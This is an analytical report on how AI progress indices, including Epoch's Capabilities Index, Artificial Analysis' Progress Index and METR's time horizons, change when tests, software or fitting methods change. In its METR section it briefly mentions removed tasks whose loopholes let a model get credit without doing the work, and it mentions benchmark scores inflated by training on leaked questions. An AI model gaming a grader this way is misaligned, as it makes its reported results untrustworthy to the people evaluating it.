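The index now uses a Bayesian fit. The software draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores, instead of finding one best set. Epoch AI reports each model's average across these sets and a range that covers the middle 90%. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to allow direct comparisons between models.

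In each of these sets, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two anchors therefore have no uncertainty of their own, and the range for any other model describes its position relative to them. If new results widened the estimated gap between the anchors by 5% and left every other model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged, each point would stand for 5% more ability, because the anchors must stay 20 points apart. Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 174 to about 172, and the rise from GPT-4's 122 would shrink from 52 points to 49.5. Comparing the growth rates of two periods would be safer, because both rates would shrink by the same proportion unless GPT-5 was one of the points on the trend.

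Epoch AI may also revisit the anchors, and each refit can slightly shift the scores even of models with no new results. The Rosetta Stone paper shows a small shift of this kind between its main analysis, which uses data from 2023 onwards, and a second analysis that adds about 100 older scores.

| Model | Ability, main analysis | Ability with older data added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |
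| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3, high effort | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 2.61 |

The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrinks by 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99 units, although neither model's own results changed. The difference of 0.06 units equals about six weeks of progress at the paper's rate.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched version 1 of its Progress Index on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* describes the Progress Index as a scale that stays consistent over time, so readers can compare models released years apart. The company keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models, for instance in its charts of each developer's best model.

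Artificial Analysis has moved progress charts to this scale, including separate lines for countries and for open and closed models. It also uses the new index to set the thresholds in charts that track the cost and speed of a given level of capability over time. A stable scale matters even more for these charts than for a frontier series. A threshold of 50 on the Intelligence Index would have meant a higher level of capability after each move to harder tests, so AI would have seemed to get cheaper more slowly than it did.

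The company summarizes its method in one line, which describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. The company's charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The summary doesn't specify which evaluations count, how the company sets the scale's zero point and unit, or whether refitting can change old scores. Without those details, outsiders can't reproduce a growth rate from the index or judge how much a future version might change that rate.

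Artificial Analysis has two advantages for this kind of estimate. It runs its tests itself under standard conditions, whereas Epoch AI has to combine results from many sources. It also keeps running some tests after dropping them from the Intelligence Index. For example, it still lists IFBench and GDPval-AA among its additional evaluations, so new models can have scores on the same tests as models from earlier versions of the index. It has retired others, including MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, and those can no longer connect old models to new ones.

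### The August 2026 replay

In August 2026, before the Progress Index came out, the blogger datamager built a similar scale from the company's published results. The top score on the Intelligence Index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, while the frontier model had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Datamager reconstructed four versions of the index from archived leaderboards and fitted a single scale to them.

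Unlike Epoch AI's index, the replay never changes a model's score once it is set. The fixed scores of the models that take a new test determine its difficulty, and the test then helps to score newer models. The SAT, a college entrance exam, instead links one year's exam to the next by repeating a few questions of known difficulty. Datamager anchored the scale on models rather than questions because test questions leak into training data, while a released model stays the same.

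The scale sets o1 at 1200. GPT-4 Turbo scored 530, GPT-5 scored 1571, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader at the time, scored 1900. The best open model, Kimi K3, was 54 points behind Sol. The top score rose by nearly 1900 points in three and a half years.

The design keeps old scores fixed when new tests are added, so the fact that they didn't change is not evidence that they are accurate. A more useful check was to measure frozen models again with a new set of tests, and their new scores were within 1% of the old ones. At a score of 1900, 1% is 19 points, or two to three weeks of growth at the replay's rates. If the same models also helped set the difficulty of the new tests, the method guaranteed some of that agreement.

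Datamager contrasts this 1% with the 30% average change that one version break caused in the published index. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If o1 had been set at 0 instead of 1200, the same 19 points would be 2.7% of Sol's score.

The replay uses two growth rates, 519 and 302 points a year. The faster rate is close to the average of about 540 since early 2023. The slower rate is nearer to the recent pace, since the frontier gained 329 points in about a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From a score of 1900, the two rates lead to 2667 and 2346 at the end of 2027. Datamager presents these as projections to check against future releases, not as predictions.

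### Forecasting when tests fill up

A common scale for models and tests also makes it possible to estimate when a test will become saturated. Datamager's threshold is an expected score above 90% for the best models. On a logistic curve, a model reaches 90% when

C = D + ln(9)/α

On the ECI scale, this happens at about 156 for ARC-AGI and 173 for WeirdML, even though the two are equally difficult. If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured after September 2024, it would reach 173 more than a year after it reached 156.

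The forecasts for the Artificial Analysis tests can be compared with what the company did over the next three months.

| Test | Forecast of saturation | What happened to it in the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Already saturated | Removed on 4 September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About October 2026 | Replaced on 7 September |
| AA-LCR | Early 2027 | Removed on 27 October |
| CritPt | Early 2027 | Replaced by a harder subset on 27 October |
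| τ³-Banking | After 2028 | Replaced on 7 September |
| SciCode | After 2028 | Removed on 27 October |

The forecast for GPQA Diamond was right, since Artificial Analysis gave saturation as its reason for removing the test. The forecast for CritPt looks reasonable. GPT-6 Astra's result on the hard subset in October is equivalent to 84% on all 70 questions, although the questions had been revised and models could run code. The other rows are weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy, because maintainers also replace tests to cover new kinds of work or to keep questions private. All six tests had left the index or changed by the end of October, so saturation dates are poor predictors of the next version break.

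The dates also depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the frontier must rise 300 points to saturate a test, that takes seven months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. To avoid running out of useful tests, datamager suggests keeping at least three that are harder than the frontier and replacing any likely to saturate within six months. In August, only two tests were harder than the frontier.

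### What the method cannot recover

Unlike a simple splice, IRT can connect two tests indirectly, through several other tests and models, but its estimates are still poor where there are few connections. Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. According to online notes about Epoch AI, few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

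Saturated tests help connect models on the common scale but add little precision to the estimates of their ability. Under the ECI's assumptions about noise, a score of 99% determines a model's ability only a fifth as precisely as a score of 50% on the same test. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would not get a rating until somebody ran it on harder ones.

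Very hard tests cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them. Scores for the newest models can also be very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports faster growth since April 2024, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range covers about six months of progress.

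The problems caused by assuming a single ability are harder to fix with more data. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an axis for older question-answering tests. The extra axes make the result less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates at which AI would match various groups of people by months or even years.

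On a single scale, real progress can also look like an easy test. Suppose Middle and New have the same ability, 2 logits, on all the existing tests, but New is far better at agent work. A new agent test arrives after Middle's retirement, so Middle never takes it, and New scores 73%. The fit gives the test a difficulty of 1 logit and shows no progress from Middle to New. If Middle had also taken the test and scored 27%, the fit would have placed New ahead. It would still have understated New's lead in agent work, because the older tests show no difference between them.

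The opposite error occurs when developers train for particular tests. If newer models do better on old benchmarks because the questions have leaked, the fit overestimates their ability. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models train for tests more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look too small.

Finally, the even spacing of the scale depends on the formula. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. But an analyst could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict every benchmark score equally well. Lewis raises a similar objection to every existing measure of AI. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points instead. On their scale, o1-mini at high effort is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

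Some researchers avoid part of the problem by working with individual questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) audits benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure. A fit to average scores can't do this, and it also gives a benchmark double weight if someone splits it in two. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses questions already rated for difficulty on each dimension, and finds almost entirely linear progress. But no question in its current set is above level 5, so its estimates for the strongest models are weak.

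### Refitting the past or freezing it

Refitting lets later evidence improve earlier estimates. When reviewers found the errors in FrontierMath, Epoch AI could adjust the old scores and recalculate every model's ability. A frozen scale would have kept any ability estimates that relied on the faulty problems. A new model may also have only a few results at launch, and if some of them were lucky, a frozen scale would keep its ability estimate too high, which matters especially for a frontier series.

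Freezing can also let errors build up, much like chain drift, because each new test gets its difficulty estimate from frozen models and each new model gets its ability estimate from those tests. If every version adds an independent error of about 10 points, the typical error after four versions is 20 points. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is 40 points, or between four and seven weeks of growth at the replay's two rates.

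Freezing keeps published figures valid. Someone who quoted GPT-5's score of 1571 in August 2026 could still use it a year later, and a maintainer couldn't change the measured growth rate for 2025 by adding a test in 2027. With a refitted index, an analyst has to take every score from the same download. If GPT-4's ability came from the first column of the Rosetta Stone table above and GPT-5's from the second, the gap would be 1.01 units, which matches neither fit.

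Maintainers can get most of both benefits by refitting the index and archiving every earlier set of scores with its date. Readers could then take growth rates from the latest fit and use the archive to see how much refitting alone has changed them.

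## How METR's change of task suite altered its doubling time

METR's measured growth rate changed when it moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1 in January 2026, even though in principle it doesn't need overlap models to join two versions. Unlike Epoch AI and datamager, METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to finish it, and an hour of human work should mean the same on any set of tasks.

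### From task results to a doubling time

METR's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measure is based mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

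Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, so β is about 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

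METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model never changes an old model's horizon, whereas refitting the ECI can change old models' scores. To calculate the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the record horizons, plotted by release date. The later edition of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

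### What changed in January 2026

METR made the new version because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The table shows the main changes METR reported, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
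| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Test software | Vivaria | Inspect |
| Doubling time, 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using some old estimates |
| Doubling time, 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time, 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were unchanged. Most of the tasks it removed or updated had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work.

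At the doubling time since 2023, the horizon grows 4.6-fold a year on version 1.0 and 6.9-fold on version 1.1. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, which is roughly how much the doubling time shrank, while the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. At these rates, a one-year forecast from each version's own estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives a horizon of 22 hours on version 1.0 and 37 hours on version 1.1.

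The estimated doubling time shifted by 34 days, to 131 days, which is more than one would expect from chance when the two suites have most of the old tasks in common. The new estimate is just inside the old confidence interval, but that interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. As METR points out, the overlap between the suites means their intervals can't simply be compared.

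Most of the difference between growth before 2024 and growth since then comes from the choice of starting date, and the new tasks made it larger. Some readers took the new version as evidence of faster AI progress. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Version 1.0's doubling time since 2024, 109 days, already implied tenfold growth, and version 1.1's, 89 days, implies seventeenfold growth.

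### Old models moved down and new ones moved up

METR published both estimates for these seven models. The last column is calculated from them and gives the change in doublings, the unit that determines the slope.

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
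| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

The first GPT-4's time horizon fell by 2 minutes and GPT-5's rose by 76, but these changes are the same size on a logarithmic scale. Both make the trend line steeper, because the first GPT-4 is near the start of the trend and GPT-5 is near the end.

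METR's two trends since 2023 also use slightly different sets of models, which could have caused part of the change in doubling time. A fairer comparison uses the same six models for both trends, those in the table that set records (Claude Opus 4 is excluded because it was behind o3). A least-squares line through their horizons has a doubling time of 172 days with the old estimates and 137 days with the new ones. This 35-day drop is almost the same as METR's, so the difference in models explains little of the change.

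Although METR was trying to measure the strongest models better, most of the drop in doubling time comes from lower estimates for the oldest models, which date from 2023. Changing only the two GPT-4 estimates cuts the doubling time from 172 to 145 days, while changing only the four newer models' estimates cuts it to 161.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason why the GPT-4 estimates were so unstable. It reanalyses results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A small change in a model's measured ability can therefore move its horizon a long way within that range, which contains all four GPT-4 estimates.

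The flat stretch also makes some doublings easier than others. Fithian concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth in that period probably required relatively little improvement in capability. The two versions agree much better beyond the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 115 days on version 1.0 and every 113 days on version 1.1.

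METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The difficulty of the added tasks affects the slope, as it did with the replacement tests in the invented index, even though METR's scale has no maximum.

### Why the full-period figure stayed at 196 days

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR combined the version 1.0 estimates with the new ones. The combined trend has the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days.

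The match is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Three of the points are identical by construction, and they also change how much the other points affect the slope. Moving a point tilts a fitted line more when its date is further from the average date. The six models above have an average release date in autumn 2024, long after both GPT-4 versions. Adding the three early models moves the average to about May 2023, between the two GPT-4 releases, so lowering the GPT-4 estimates bends the trend but hardly tilts it. With these nine models, the revisions that cut 35 days from the doubling time since 2023 would cut only about 5 days from the full-period figure. METR did find that the stitched trend was slightly less linear than the old one.

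The carried-over estimates could also be wrong for the new suite. If the horizons of all three early models had halved, as those of the GPT-4 versions roughly did, the full-period doubling time would be nearer 180 days. The drop would probably have been smaller, because these models could do only very short tasks, and the new suite has 66 of those, the same number as the old one.

### New tasks or new test software

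METR changed its software at the same time as its tasks, replacing Vivaria, which it built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source system from UK AISI. To separate the two effects, METR ran some models on both systems with the same tasks. Three models have results for every combination of suite and software. Comparing two of them, GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), shows how each change affected measured growth.

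| Tasks | Software | GPT-4o, minutes | o3, minutes | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Vivaria | 9.2 | 94 | 101 days |
| Old | Inspect | 6.0 | 78 | 91 days |
| New | Vivaria | 6 | 116 | 79 days |
| New | Inspect | 5 | 119 | 74 days |

The new tasks alone shorten the doubling time by 22 days, and the new software alone by 10. Each rate is calculated from just two models with wide confidence intervals, so the exact split is uncertain. For GPT-4o, either change alone lowers the estimate from about 9 minutes to 6, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed between 56 and 59 minutes throughout.

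METR also ran two newer models on both systems with the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the systems, and both did better on Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited those models slightly better.

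A footnote in METR's announcement provides further evidence that the new tasks mattered more than the switch from Vivaria to Inspect. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks using Vivaria, before the model was withdrawn, so Inspect did not cause its 35% fall. That model is the earliest in the trend since 2023.

### Estimates near the end of the task range

The longer tasks at first let METR measure the best models more precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on version 1.0 to 2.3 times on version 1.1. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, was wide again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than five times the estimate of 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated. Of 19 software engineering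 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

With so few failures, the estimate depends more on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fit that discourages extreme values, which had made every curve too shallow. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the same error makes the curve reach 50% at too short a length, so the mistake made growth look too fast.

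The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 151 to 159 days. METR published the January growth rates for both versions before it found the mistake, so the comparison between the two rates is probably less affected than either rate.

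The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimate more. METR tried eleven other ways of fitting success rates, and the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most of these methods gave lower estimates, by up to 35%. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses one slope for all models and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

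The standard curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the penalty as a failure at 50%, since −ln(0.001) is 6.9 and −ln(0.5) is 0.69. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon.

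A few tasks can have an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Still, the drop equals two to three months of growth at version 1.1's rates.

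Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added extra noise to the task times and extrapolated back to no noise. This suggested that frontier models' horizons would be about 30% shorter without the noise, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

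Errors in human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, all horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. By comparison, the new suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than measured.

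### The 16-hour warning and the November 2026 update

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. The suite could therefore no longer reliably measure the most capable models less than four months after METR introduced it, though it can still measure weaker ones.

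Longer tasks may not solve the problem completely. Cotra argues that a month of software work, unlike a one-hour debugging task, can usually be split into parts that different people work on at the same time. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and a project's length would be a weaker measure of its difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring projects by the time a large team would need instead.

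METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings don't convert into hours, so progress on judgement could be much slower than the doubling time suggests.

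*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a person about a week, on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the horizon had grown from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at version 1.1's rates, by Astra's release in early September 2026 it would have reached 24 hours on the trend since 2023, or 49 hours on the trend since 2024. A 40-hour week is between the two. This isn't a clean test of either rate, because the new suite has different tasks and most of its human times are estimates.

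Both news reports say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is close to version 1.1's doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Compared with the original seven months, the new 3.6 months would suggest that progress has become almost twice as fast, but the change from version 1.1 is much smaller. Both comparisons also include the effect of a new set of tasks. Testing models that already have version 1.1 horizons on the November tasks, especially the older models whose horizons changed most last time, would show how large that effect is.

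## What published speed-ups and slowdowns owe to the index behind them

When METR changed its tasks, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. Some published speed-ups in AI progress are much larger. Epoch AI reports that the growth rate on its Capabilities Index nearly doubled in April 2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Both estimates come from fitted scales, so neither can result from a simple version break like the one that lowered the top Artificial Analysis score from 73 to 53. They can still depend on which tests and models go into the scale.

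### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. That is 85% faster, though Epoch AI's headline figure is 90%.

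Adding a second line always improves the fit, so Epoch AI checked whether the improvement justified the extra parameters. The AIC was 43.6 with a break and 48.8 without one, which favours the break by about 13 to 1. In 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier series, the fit with a break scored better 90% of the time by the AIC and about 80% by a stricter criterion. This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and timing are much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

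Most of the uncertainty about size comes from the early models. Only six of the 17 records predate the break.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89–116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |

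The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG is 33 points wide, or about two years of growth at the later rate. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023, but for this study it accepted some with only three scores. It says its conclusions don't change substantially without them.

The scores in the table show that growth sped up, but the estimated size of the speed-up depends on where the earlier trend line starts. A separate line through all six records rises by 9.0 points a year, one that starts at GPT-3.5 rises by 4.1, and one that starts at GPT-4 rises by only 0.8. Growth after the break is 15.5 points a year, which implies a speed-up of 1.7, 3.8 or 19 times, respectively.

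The apparent standstill in the year after GPT-4 may be partly an artifact of scoring. GPT-4's March 2023 version scores 125.8 and its June version 121.9, and a frontier series uses the higher score. If the March version was no better than the June one, growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus was 4.9 points a year rather than 0.8.

A ceiling is an unlikely cause of the break, because ceilings make later growth look slower. Refitting is also unlikely, because the scores of GPT-4, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by only about half a point between this fit and one that Epoch AI published in 2026. Changing the distance between the scale's anchors also would not change the ratio of the slopes.

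A more serious possibility is that some of the measured speed-up could come from the choice of tests, even though no test replaced another. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and FrontierMath, a test that suits them, followed in November. When many new tests reward the same skill, the fitted scale moves towards that skill, and models that are good at it gain more than they would have on the older tests.

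Epoch AI's second study, from April 2026, provides a partial check. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including the smooth exponential missing from the first study, to early results on four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether growth changed suddenly or gradually.

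WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show a speed-up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and two of them share tests such as FrontierMath. Together they are good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but much weaker evidence about work that is harder to grade.

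### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing roughly fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The AECI covers about 300 models, according to online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent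 slope as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

The ratio depends heavily on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, almost no speed-up, to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow start can by itself produce a later speed-up. Suppose the frontier rises by a steady 15 points a year, while one company's models rise by 12 points a year for 18 months and fall 4.5 points behind. If the company catches up over the next year, its models gain 19.5 points, 1.6 times their earlier pace.

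Epoch AI's public index suggests that something like this contributed. The best Claude model's score rose from 126.6 in February 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025, or 12.5 points a year. The best score from any developer started at the same level, because Claude 3 Opus held the record, and rose by 14.8 points a year. If Anthropic had kept up with the frontier in that period, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. This adjustment is rough because it applies a difference on one scale to a ratio from another.

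The public index also supports a speed-up of about 1.4 times for the whole field. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Globaia's chart of the same index gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year. Measured from GPT-5 Pro, the record holder in October 2025, the rise is about 22 points a year. These rates are 1.2 to 1.4 times the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI found after the 2024 break in the trend. The scores come from different fits of the index and the rates depend on a few models, but they make a doubling of the field's growth rate look unlikely.

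A single jump in scores can also look like faster growth. If a company's releases are spread evenly over a year and scores jump by J points halfway through, the jump adds 1.5 × J to the slope of a least-squares line. With steady growth of 15 points a year, a 9-point jump would raise the measured slope to 28.5. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought such a jump. METR argues that a jump isn't the whole explanation, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the graph well.

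METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a fitted scale, saturation mainly makes the newest scores less precise, and faulty questions can make recent growth look too slow if the fit doesn't allow for them. Saturation is therefore more likely to hide a speed-up than to create one. Training for the tests can make growth look too fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists it, along with Anthropic's slow earlier growth, among METR's reasons why the 1.9-fold estimate could be too high.

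METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This range matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, provided AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. However, the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. If the period before October 2025 was unusually slow for Anthropic, METR's ratio overstates the speed-up relative to that baseline.

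### Measuring progress by pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies use such figures to set common limits on development. Loss has some advantages over an index, since it needs no answer key and has no version breaks if a company keeps using the same text.

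Its main drawback is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve with the reply. The table combines figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, with scores from Epoch AI's public index.

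| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

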